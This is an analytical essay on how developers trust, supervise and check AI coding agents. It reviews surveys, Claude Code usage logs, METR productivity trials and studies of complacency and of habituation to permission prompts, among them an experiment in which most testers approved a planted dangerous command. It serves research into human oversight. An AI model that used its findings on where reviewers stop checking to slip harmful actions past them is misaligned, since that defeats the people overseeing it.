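Stack Overflow added up the four answers that begin with "I trust it" and reported that 87% of respondents had some level of trust, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The increase comes largely from a change in the question. The 2025 survey asked about trust in the accuracy of AI output, and people could say that they trusted it highly or somewhat, or that they distrusted it. That year, 46% of developers said they did not trust its accuracy (Stack Overflow, 2025).

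A developer who thinks AI-written code is wrong about a third of the time, and who tests all of it, would probably have said in 2025 that she distrusted its accuracy. In 2026, with the same opinion, she could honestly choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" and be counted among the 87%.

Trust appears to fall if we add up the answers differently. Only 23% of people in 2026 trust AI for many tasks, with or without important decisions. Published figures for 2025 range from 29% in Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) to 33% in The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Neither comparison is sound, because the two surveys offered different answer choices. Stack Overflow's reports on general attitudes to AI tools look more comparable, and there the favourable share rose only from 60% to 62%. Different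 people also answer each year, and the share working on their own rose from 3.9% to 10.5%. Trust may have risen in 2026, since the models improved, but we can't tell from these surveys by how much.

The 2026 answers are more useful as a description of what developers do than of how much they trust the assistant. Nearly half of respondents said "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which is hardly a statement of trust, because someone who verifies the output catches most mistakes before they do much harm. These respondents seem to be describing which work they delegate, much like the Anthropic employees who preferred to hand over whatever was easy to check, rather than how reliable they think the assistant is. Only 6.6% said they trusted it for important decisions.

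Users who prefer to delegate work that is easy to verify may still rely on an AI for work that isn't. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a study of scientific programming, cites experimental evidence that people rely on an AI more when its output is harder to check. A developer could prefer to delegate work that she can check in a minute, and still accept a long result without checking it on a busy afternoon because checking would take an hour.

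### From approving each step to watching the agent

Usage logs offer evidence of what people do as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks the user's permission before each action. The user can turn on auto-approve, which lets it act without asking, and can interrupt it at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how the use of auto-approve and interruptions varies with the number of sessions a user has had.

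People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of them, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), while more experienced users interrupted in around 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every action in advance, let the agent work, and step in when something goes wrong.

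The explanation is plausible, and it fits what some developers report. Four of the 13 whom Huang and colleagues observed followed the agent's reasoning as it worked, so that they could intervene. Experienced users also interrupted more often, which is evidence against the simplest kind of complacency, since we would expect users who had stopped paying attention to interrupt less.

The same figures can also be read less favorably. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that experienced users give agents more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still did not interrupt about 91% of turns. Nobody recorded whether they were watching during those turns.

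### Other ways to get the same numbers

Users who reached 750 sessions may have been different from the start. Anthropic counted only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged at least about five a day. Suppose a fifth of new users always auto-approve everything and the rest never do. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, it will make up 40% of the users who get there, so the average auto-approval rate will double without anyone having learned to trust the agent. Such a clean split is unrealistic, but people who prefer to give an agent more freedom could easily be the ones who use it most.

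The default setting matters too. Everyone starts with manual approval, so use of auto-approve is almost certain to rise as people discover the option and tire of clicking, as Anthropic acknowledges. Many users in Wu and colleagues' survey also approved some actions without looking closely, so manual approval doesn't guarantee careful supervision. Some of the new users in Anthropic's data may have lost very little supervision when they stopped approving each step.

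Turning on auto-approve could by itself raise the interruption rate. A user who approves each step can refuse one she doesn't like, but under auto-approve she has to interrupt instead. Suppose people interrupt auto-approved turns five times as often as other turns, sessions of both kinds have the same number of turns, and nothing else changes with experience. Moving from 20% to 40% auto-approved sessions would then raise the interruption rate from 5% to about 7%. To reach 9%, people would have to interrupt auto-approved turns about 21 times as often as other turns, so this effect probably explains only part of the rise.

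Longer turns could explain more of the increase. A user who is equally likely to step in during any minute will interrupt more turns if each turn lasts longer. Turns about 1.8 times as long would be enough to raise the share interrupted from 5% to 9%. Experienced users may well give the agent longer and harder jobs, which Anthropic also mentions as a possible reason. If so, they could watch as closely as before, or a little less closely, and still interrupt more turns.

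Long jobs also make it impractical to approve every step. Among requests that other companies' software sent to Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on highly complex ones. So a user might turn on auto-approve because her tasks have grown, even if her opinion of the agent hasn't changed.

The effect of better models is harder to separate from the effect of experience. Someone who signed up in late September and reached 750 sessions probably did so after Opus 4.5 came out, while the figures for new users include many sessions from before it. Anthropic points out that the longest turns grew smoothly, from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, without jumping at model releases. This suggests that better models weren't the only cause of longer turns, but it is weak evidence about why people approved actions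 automatically. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Among users in general, interruptions rose with experience, so the two trends probably have partly different causes.

Users also interrupted for reasons other than stopping a mistake. A model sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% of cases the user already had enough help, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

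Overall, the evidence supports a modest version of Anthropic's reading. Some experienced users replace approval with monitoring, and the figures rule out a general collapse of attention. They don't show that the typical user makes this change, or that the users who make it supervise better. It would help to follow the same people over time and to compare interruptions per minute in auto-approved and manually approved sessions. It would help even more to know whether people interrupt when the agent is making a mistake or roughly at random.

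Approval comes before an action, while an interruption can come too late. Usually this doesn't matter, because a developer can undo a bad edit. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of actions through its API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But agents take many actions, around ten per prompt on average in Claude Code. If the same 0.8% applied there and each action carried the risk independently, about one prompt in thirteen would lead to at least one irreversible action. A user can let the agent edit files freely and still require approval for irreversible actions, which keeps most of the speed and reduces the danger.

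### The same engineers six months apart

Following the same people over time avoids the problem that experienced users may have been different from the start. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 eligible users of AI assistants answered both surveys.

The engineers rated how much time they spent on six tasks compared with working without AI, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more). Three of the tasks involved creating software and three involved verifying it:

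| Group of tasks | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Designing, writing and refactoring | 2.51 | 2.40 |
| Reviewing, testing and debugging | 2.77 | 2.92 |
| Difference | 0.26 | 0.53 |

Neither group changed significantly by itself, but the difference between them did. The engineers had moved towards verification only in relative terms, because their score of 2.92 was still just below the midpoint. On average, they felt they spent slightly less time on verification than they would have without AI.

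Vella and Blincoe suspect that the six categories miss part of the work. Engineers also described telling the assistant what they wanted, judging its output while they were still writing, and fixing or integrating the result. An engineer may not think of glancing over a suggestion as "code review". Vella and Blincoe propose calling all of this "supervisory engineering work". Much of it takes place before there is any output to check. For example, one participant broke a job into smaller modules to try to keep the assistant on tasks it handles well.

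Between the two questionnaires, 40% of engineers raised their rating for time spent reviewing and 23% lowered it. One recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking" six months earlier. Another now spent more time asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure. More experience doesn't lead everyone to trust the tools more. Whether people ought to check more or less as they learn depends on whether they began by expecting too much or too little.

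The share of all respondents who named maintainability (how easily people can change the code later) as their main worry rose from 3% to 19%. Maintainability was also the only concern whose ranking changed significantly among those who answered both questionnaires. This is encouraging, because hard-to-maintain code is one of the failures that take longest to show up. Vella and Blincoe didn't ask where the worry came from. The engineers may have gone back to change code that an assistant wrote for them months before, or they may have picked up the worry from colleagues or the internet.

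The study also has a selection problem, because two in five of the original respondents didn't make it into the matched group and anyone who had given up on AI assistants was ineligible. Of the engineers who answered both times, 82% had changed their combination of tools, and the average number of tools per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9. Some of what looks like growing familiarity with an assistant is therefore a response to a different assistant. The researchers also didn't record how long people had been using AI before October 2024, so six more months could have mattered much more to some engineers than to others. Most of the tools were less autonomous than the agents that followed.

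### Long use and knowing the subject

None of these studies shows that people supervise an assistant more successfully after using it for longer. Anthropic's June 2026 analysis of Claude Code sessions does measure success, but it compares people by their expertise in the task, so someone who has used Claude Code a thousand times can still count as a novice.

In the study's average session, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. People rated as experts in the subject got more work out of each instruction. A typical novice prompt led the assistant to take about five actions and write 600 words, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert prompt.

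Much of that gap arises because experts bring jobs that call for long stretches of work. When the researchers compared people doing similar kinds of work of similar value, in the same month and with the same family of models, each step up the five-point scale of expertise was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that still leaves a difference of about 41% more actions and 63% more output, compared with 140% and more than 400% in the raw figures.

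The advantage is clearest when something goes wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, 15% of those rated expert still ended in success with hard evidence, compared with 4% of those rated novice. Novices gave up on 19% of troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Users who understand the problem can tell the agent what it has misunderstood, rather than only reporting that it still isn't working.

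Anthropic's method of rating expertise makes the comparison a little circular. A model rated expertise by how precisely people gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. These are signs of good supervision as well as subject knowledge, and a person could have learned some of them from long use of the tool. The study therefore probably attributes to domain knowledge some of the effect of practice with agents.

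Two comparisons would separate the effect of knowing a subject from the effect of experience with the tool. One would compare people who know a subject equally well but have used an agent for a month or a year. The other would compare experts and novices who have spent equal time on the tool. Anthropic measured time on the tool in February and success in June, so it would need to combine the two datasets. Until someone does, it is safer not to treat the rise in auto-approve as a sign of skill.

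### How much can users put into words?

Users can describe much of what they do. The four early adopters whom Ververs and colleagues studied had published detailed accounts of how they framed tasks, chose what the agent should see, set up safe environments for it and reviewed its work. These four are unusually good at explaining themselves, but ordinary developers write things down too. In Huang and colleagues' study, 18 of the 99 survey respondents and three of the 13 observed developers gave the agent standing rules that described the project's requirements or corrected habits they had noticed. Such a rule records a small part of the user's trust model in a form that a colleague can copy.

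People mostly write down procedures, and find it harder to explain how they recognise that something is off. An engineer in Vella and Blincoe's study considered it essential to notice when a model "has lost the thread of the problem" and to halt it, but this doesn't explain how to notice. Another engineer found that an assistant failed when asked to "Track the width of this react component" but succeeded when told to do it with a React reference. The engineer could report both prompts exactly, but beyond "be more specific", it is harder to turn them into advice that would help with the next component.

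Even the procedures keep changing. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers supervise an agent from configuration and planning through to verification, using ad hoc, evolving practices and rules of thumb to cope with the agent's uncertainty. One of Huang and colleagues' participants called prompting a matter of "trial and error", and people who are still experimenting may not have a settled method to report.

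Some of what experienced users know may be tacit, meaning they act on it but can't fully put it into words. Anthropic suggests something like this in proposing that experienced users interrupt more because they have better instincts for when they need to step in. That may be right, but surveys and logs of interruptions can't confirm it, because surveys only collect what people are able to say and logs don't show what prompted each interruption.

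A researcher could test fairly directly whether developers' instinct about what to check goes beyond the rules they state. She could ask developers for their rules, then give them a mix of sound and faulty outputs from their own agents and see which ones they examine closely. If they pick out the faulty outputs more often than they would by following their stated rules, they know something they haven't said, and asking about particular cases might bring it out, as it did with the nurses in Kahneman and Klein's example. If they do no better, the instinct adds nothing, and a new user could get as much from a list of the rules.

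## How accurate are experienced users' judgements when tested?

A developer can state her rules for trusting an AI agent clearly and still be wrong about the agent. She can misjudge whether a particular migration it wrote is correct, or start with a wrong idea of how often it gets migrations right. She can also be wrong to believe that it helps her overall, for example by saving her two hours a day.

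Any of these judgements can be wrong while the others are right. She could spot every faulty migration and still overestimate the time she saves. She could also know how often the agent fails at migrations without being able to tell which ones are faulty.

The feedback differs too. If she runs a migration on a copy of the database, she usually finds out quickly whether it worked, and by keeping a tally of checked migrations she slowly learns how often the agent gets them right. To learn how much time the agent saves, she would have to do the same work again without the agent or any memory of the first attempt. We therefore expect people to be especially bad at judging the overall benefit, and a well-known experiment suggests that they are.

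### METR's trial of time saved

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

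Each developer listed tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took two hours on average.

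| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured effect is 2% to 39% more time. The developers reported their own hours, but the slowdown was about the same when the researchers timed the work from screen recordings.

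Developers were too optimistic about AI's average effect on their speed by 43 percentage points before the tasks and 39 points afterwards, so doing the tasks taught them very little about it. They never saw how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse. Some may also have mistaken ease for speed, since one said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though others noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which would be reasonable if they valued the ease.

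Developers who can tell good AI output from bad could still produce this result if they underestimate how long each attempt with the agent takes. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand and the agent produces a usable result 40% of the time. The developer knows this rate exactly, recognises every bad result and then does the job herself. If an attempt with the agent takes 20 minutes, including prompting, waiting and reading, the job takes 56 minutes on average (20 + 0.6 × 60), and she saves a little time. If an attempt takes 30 minutes, the average is 66 and she loses time. If she remembers those 30 minutes as 20, she will believe that the agent speeds her up.

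Participants in the trial seem to have been fairly strict with the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 75% said they read every line of AI-written code. After a colleague reviewed their work, they spent an average of 15 minutes fixing tasks done with AI and 9 minutes fixing the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence that they weren't missing many more faults when using AI, because reviewers miss faults too.

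### Did experience with the tools help?

Prior experience with AI tools made no clear difference to the slowdown. Nearly all the developers had used language models before, most of them for tens to hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor. Developers who had used Cursor slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI barely changed the result.

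Becker and colleagues also grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had spent with Cursor by then. They saw no large differences over the first 50 hours. Only one developer had more than 50 hours, and that developer was faster with AI than without it. The skill may take more than 50 hours to acquire, or this developer may have been unusual from the start, or may have become slower at working without AI, which would also make the assistant look more helpful. These comparisons test whether experienced users gained more from AI, but not whether they judged the gain more accurately.

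The developers did better at predicting where AI would help most. On tasks where they expected it to cut the time by at least a third, it didn't slow them down. The less help they expected, the more it slowed them. So their forecasts of time saved were badly calibrated but had some discrimination.

A user can correct this kind of error without getting better at forecasting. If she uses AI whenever she expects to save any time, she will often lose time, but she may avoid much of that loss by using it only when she expects to save at least a third. The groups of tasks behind this finding are small, and Becker and colleagues caution against relying on any single breakdown of their data.

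### Does the slowdown hold for 2026 tools?

The slowdown METR found in its first trial probably no longer holds. It started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the figure was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

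Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the real gains were larger, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers also found it hard to report their hours when they worked on something else while an agent was running.

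In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this type of trial can no longer measure by how much. A METR researcher also collected 5,305 transcripts of seven colleagues' work with the agent Claude Code in January 2026, and had a model estimate how long each job would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR (2026) treats as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

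In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), every participant had an AI model, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without one. Participants spent eight hours making a script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. This pilot suggests that newer models help people a good deal more than slightly older ones, but it doesn't measure the total benefit over working without AI.

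It is less clear whether people have become better at estimating the benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. That would mean 67% less time per task, far more than the 4% and 18% from the second trial. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the trial probably understated the gains and the survey covered different people using newer tools. But METR has other reasons to doubt the self-reports. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. Seven respondents claimed on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. The researchers could inspect the public output of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

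A user's belief can also become accurate without the user learning anything. In the first trial, developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, and they were badly wrong. Among developers who returned for the second trial, the measured saving was 18%. The tools had improved, so anyone who still held the old belief would by then have been about right.

### Do developers notice how their work changes?

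In METR's first trial, developers misjudged how long their work took. Developers may also miss changes in how they work. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two years of activity logs from 800 developers who used JetBrains code editors. Half had used the company's AI assistant every month from April to October 2024, and the other half had never used it. The researchers also surveyed 62 professionals who used AI about how their work had changed.

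JetBrains' *Understanding AI’s Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026) sets the logged trends from October 2022 to October 2024 beside the survey answers:

| Logged activity | Trend per month, AI users | Trend per month, non-users | What surveyed AI users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | up almost 600 | up 75 | over 80%: productivity rose |
| Deletions and undos | up about 100 | up about 7 | half: no change in editing; about 40%: more |
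| Returns to the editor from other windows | up about 6 | down about 7 | about half: no change in switching between tasks; a quarter: more |
| Debugging sessions started | no significant change | slight fall | almost half: code quality rose |

The widest gap is in editing. Deletions rose steeply among AI users, yet only about 40% of the survey respondents thought they edited their code more than before.

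But the survey respondents were not the people in the logs, so nobody's answers were compared with their own behaviour, and a respondent who reported no change may have been right about herself. The questions also don't quite match the logs, because the survey asked how often people edited their own code, while a log counts every deletion, including deletions of code an assistant wrote. People who type more also delete more, so a respondent thinking of the share of her code that she reworks could truthfully have answered "no change".

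JetBrains regards productivity as the one point where its logs and survey match, but the logs measure typed characters, and typing more isn't the same as getting more done. An assistant that writes much of the code might even reduce typing. The study is best read as a reason for caution about self-reports, including those of Vella and Blincoe's engineers, who rated how their own time had shifted over six months. It doesn't test whether users know how reliable their assistant is.

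### Security, where feedback is rare

A better test of whether users know where an assistant is weak would look at tasks where they seldom notice its failures. Security is a good candidate, because code with a security hole usually works normally until somebody attacks it.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched them complete a security-relevant coding task with an AI agent. None mentioned security requirements in their first prompt, although some had just described the relevant vulnerabilities in the interview.

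The engineers also trusted the assistant about equally with routine template code and with security-critical code. Equal trust would be a mistake even if the assistant were equally reliable at both, since a fault in a login system can do far more harm than one in a template. Bappy and colleagues found that assistants tended to produce code that worked but left out security measures unless someone asked for them, so the assistant was probably less reliable with security-critical code.

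Leaving security out of the first prompt doesn't prove that an engineer would have released insecure code. Bappy and colleagues think that developers who use AI now consider security when they review code rather than when they write it. A review comes late, though, and competes with deadlines. The engineers may also have taken less care with an exercise than they would with real customers' data, although an interview about security should have made them more careful.

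Some had invented their own safeguards. They restricted what an agent could do, kept prompt templates that included a request for secure code, or asked the assistant at the end whether any security concerns remained. These safeguards worked when people used them, but nothing in their tools or companies prompted them to.

Bappy and colleagues compared 15 engineers in three groups: those who entered the profession before AI assistants, those who adopted them mid-career, and those who had always worked with them. An engineer's group didn't reliably predict how well they handled security. This is weak evidence about long use of an assistant, because the groups reflect when people started their careers, and a sample this small could have revealed only a very large difference.

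### Can users tell whether a particular output is right?

Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

Mathematics problems are useful for testing users' judgements because a researcher can mark the answers. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German university, carried out over about six months with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included four problems, ranging from a simple percentage to finding the best solution under several constraints. People who used ChatGPT on a problem said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

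Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 81%, 67% and finally 48% on the hardest, but confidence fell much less. On the hardest problem, the share of people who believed their solution was correct was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who had it right. The share who thought they could prove it was about 14 points lower than the share who believed it, so some people believed their solution was correct even though they didn't think they could prove it.

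With so few participants, the 48% could be off by nearly 20 points in either direction. The gap between confidence and accuracy is large enough that some overconfidence is likely, though the people who answered the confidence questions may not be exactly the same as those whose solutions the researchers marked. Because the gap compares two averages, it measures calibration but not discrimination, which is whether confident people were right more often than others. If 82% of people are confident and 48% are right, the confident group could include everyone who was right or leave many of them out.

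Jones and colleagues' experiment with undergraduates comes closer to measuring whether users can tell right answers from wrong ones. On a question they felt sure about, students agreed with the chatbot more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. But they were new to the chatbot, and it was trying to persuade them.

### Do months of use improve discrimination?

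Daily AI use among Hümmer and colleagues' participants rose from 52% in the first survey to 96% in the last. We can't tell whether their judgement improved over the same period, because people joined and left between surveys and there was no comparison group. METR's survey has a similar limitation. Respondents with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains, which could mean that they use the tools better, that they exaggerate more, or that people who gain little stop using them.

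Repeated use can make a mistaken belief harder to shift. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 people, who could use AI for simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking. Participants overestimated how much time and effort AI saved them and underestimated how much they used it. Those who had used AI earlier in the session went on to use it more, and their misjudgement of the time saved became more entrenched. A single session is very different from a year of work, but the finding is a reason not to assume that practice alone corrects errors.

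None of these studies compares how well people with different amounts of experience tell an assistant's right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent to half of a group of new users now and to the other half six months later. METR's recruitment problems suggest that few software developers would agree to wait, so the researchers might need a workplace where people are just starting to use agents. Random assignment would matter because people who choose to use an agent for six months may have had better judgement from the start. It would also keep the halves similar in subject knowledge, which is linked to success in Anthropic's session data.

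After six months, both halves would judge the same 40 pieces of work by the agent, 20 sound and 20 faulty. For each piece, they would first see only the request and estimate the chance that the agent got it right. They would then read the result, without running it, and estimate again. The researchers could score each set of estimates by how often a person gives a sound result a higher chance of being right than a faulty one. Guessing would score 50%. To test calibration, they would need a separate set of work with a natural mix of successes and failures, because an agent isn't typically wrong half the time.

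With 40 results, one person's score would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points. If people's true ability also varies by about 5 points, roughly 60 people in each half of the experiment would be enough to detect an improvement from 70% to 75% in most cases.

Asking people for one estimate from the request alone and another after they read the result would show what they had learned. If the experienced half did better only on the first estimate, they would have learned which tasks to check but not how to find the faults. To find them, they would still need a test they could run or a colleague who knows the subject.

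## Why does checking decline with long use?

Knowing which of an agent's tasks need checking only helps a developer who still checks them. In her first week with a coding agent, a developer reads every command before she approves it. A year later she approves most of them while thinking about something else, and she couldn't say when that changed. She may have learned, correctly, that the commands are nearly always harmless, or she may have grown so used to them that she would approve a harmful one too. Her usage log would look much the same in either case, and she may not know which explanation is right.

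### Complacency and habituation

Researchers studied this problem in operators of automated equipment long before AI assistants existed. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. Misuse can lead people to monitor the automation badly or make biased decisions. The paper also lists several factors that affect monitoring, including the operator's workload, the machine's reliability and consistency, and how noticeable its status indicators are.

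Complacency, meaning reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked, is a form of misuse. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Operators naturally look at the task they have to do by hand. Developers who use agents often have competing tasks too, because they can do something else while the agent works. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

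Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't remove it. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that attention declines quickly in aviation, healthcare, industrial safety and security, regardless of expertise or motivation. Some researchers object that laboratory studies of vigilance exaggerate the decline, because experienced operators can compensate with their knowledge of the situation and procedures. But even if they can, a developer's expertise mostly helps her recognise a fault once she is looking at it, and does little to prompt her to check.

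Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a signal they have met many times. It differs from complacency, in which a developer watches the agent less because it has usually worked. A habituated developer stops reading permission prompts (the agent's requests to run a command or open a file) because she has seen so many, and she can approve them unread even if she distrusts the agent. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such prompts. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, and found that the care people took depended on time pressure and the importance of the task as well as on trust.

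### Why rare failures are hard to catch

A permission prompt is much like an alarm, and most alarms about rare events are false. Suppose one command in 10,000 is harmful, and an agent asks permission for every harmful command and for 5% of the harmless ones. For every 10,000 commands, the user sees about 501 prompts, of which 500 are false alarms. If she gets 50 prompts a day, she is asked about a harmful command about once every two working weeks. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and think false alarms often arise because designers don't consider how rare the danger is. In their terms, a developer who ignores prompts is both neglecting the alarm and relying too much on the agent.

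She also gets little practice at catching harmful commands. Wu and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation that the less often a system fails, the less practised people become at catching the failures that remain. Our developer reads hundreds of harmless commands for each harmful one, so she learns what harmless commands look like but rarely sees a harmful one.

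Failures are even harder to catch when nothing visibly goes wrong. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a fault that the tests didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

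Participants found and fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A third of the tasks had a silent fault, so these faults were far more common in this experiment than harmful commands are in ordinary work. Participants therefore had more reason to look for faults than most users do.

Participants with more experience of AI agents were no better at catching the faults. This is close to the comparison of experienced and inexperienced users that other studies lack. However, with 36 participants, the study could have detected only a fairly strong relationship, and the agent and its interface were new to everyone. Knowledge of Python did help. Beginners caught 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers caught 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

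### The planted command

The largest test of how people handle permission prompts comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

A 97% approval rate doesn't show that people were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of prompts if only one in 500 were harmful. The comparison with plans is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a developer may send back a harmless plan for many reasons, such as preferring a different design. Still, the 39% figure for plans shows that users from the same population do object when they have something substantial to read and a decision to make.

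Anthropic's experiment is better evidence because the right answer was known. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% of those who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts.

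We would expect habituation to cause that decline, but the decline accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses. If everyone had done as well as the early group, about 179 testers would have refused the command instead of 143. The other misses would have happened anyway, perhaps because testers were already in the habit of clicking, didn't recognise the danger or didn't much care.

The testers had little reason to care, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, although they didn't know what the study was measuring.

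Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures compare different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, in which case some of the decline would reflect differences between the testers rather than how long they had been working. A single session also can't show what happens over a year, because even a real decline might reverse after a night's sleep.

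Anthropic also had a reason to choose a test on which human approval would do badly, because it published these figures to explain why an automated reviewer would replace most permission prompts by default. It reported that this reviewer stopped 89% of the same commands. The figures may well be right, and an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, gives them some support. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and a human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do.

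Many users have turned off some permission prompts. Anthropic reported that nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Like the rise of auto-approve with experience, this is a choice rather than a lapse of attention, though people may well make it because they noticed that they had stopped reading the prompts.

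### Careful with code, less careful with actions

A developer can stop checking one part of an agent's work while still checking another closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the careful code reviewers often approved some actions without a close look, as did 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance, so we can infer little from careful code review about whether someone reads permission prompts.

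How closely developers checked depended partly on the type of action. Thirty-six per cent of developers often let the agent use the internet or connected tools without a close look, compared with 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed in the code, were more careful about several of the riskier actions. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

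Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The result gives little support to the idea that warning people about incidents makes them read prompts.

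How much autonomy developers gave their agents depended much more on the developer than on the activity. We wouldn't expect this if people set autonomy mainly by weighing the risks of each activity. Developers who gave the agent more freedom also didn't compensate with closer approval or extra safeguards. In 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action that Wu and colleagues tested, developers who gave more autonomy also approved more often without close review, and in none did they do so less often.

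These are people's accounts of their own habits, collected at one point in time, so they can't show that anyone's checking declined. Wu and colleagues also point out that approving a familiar or low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

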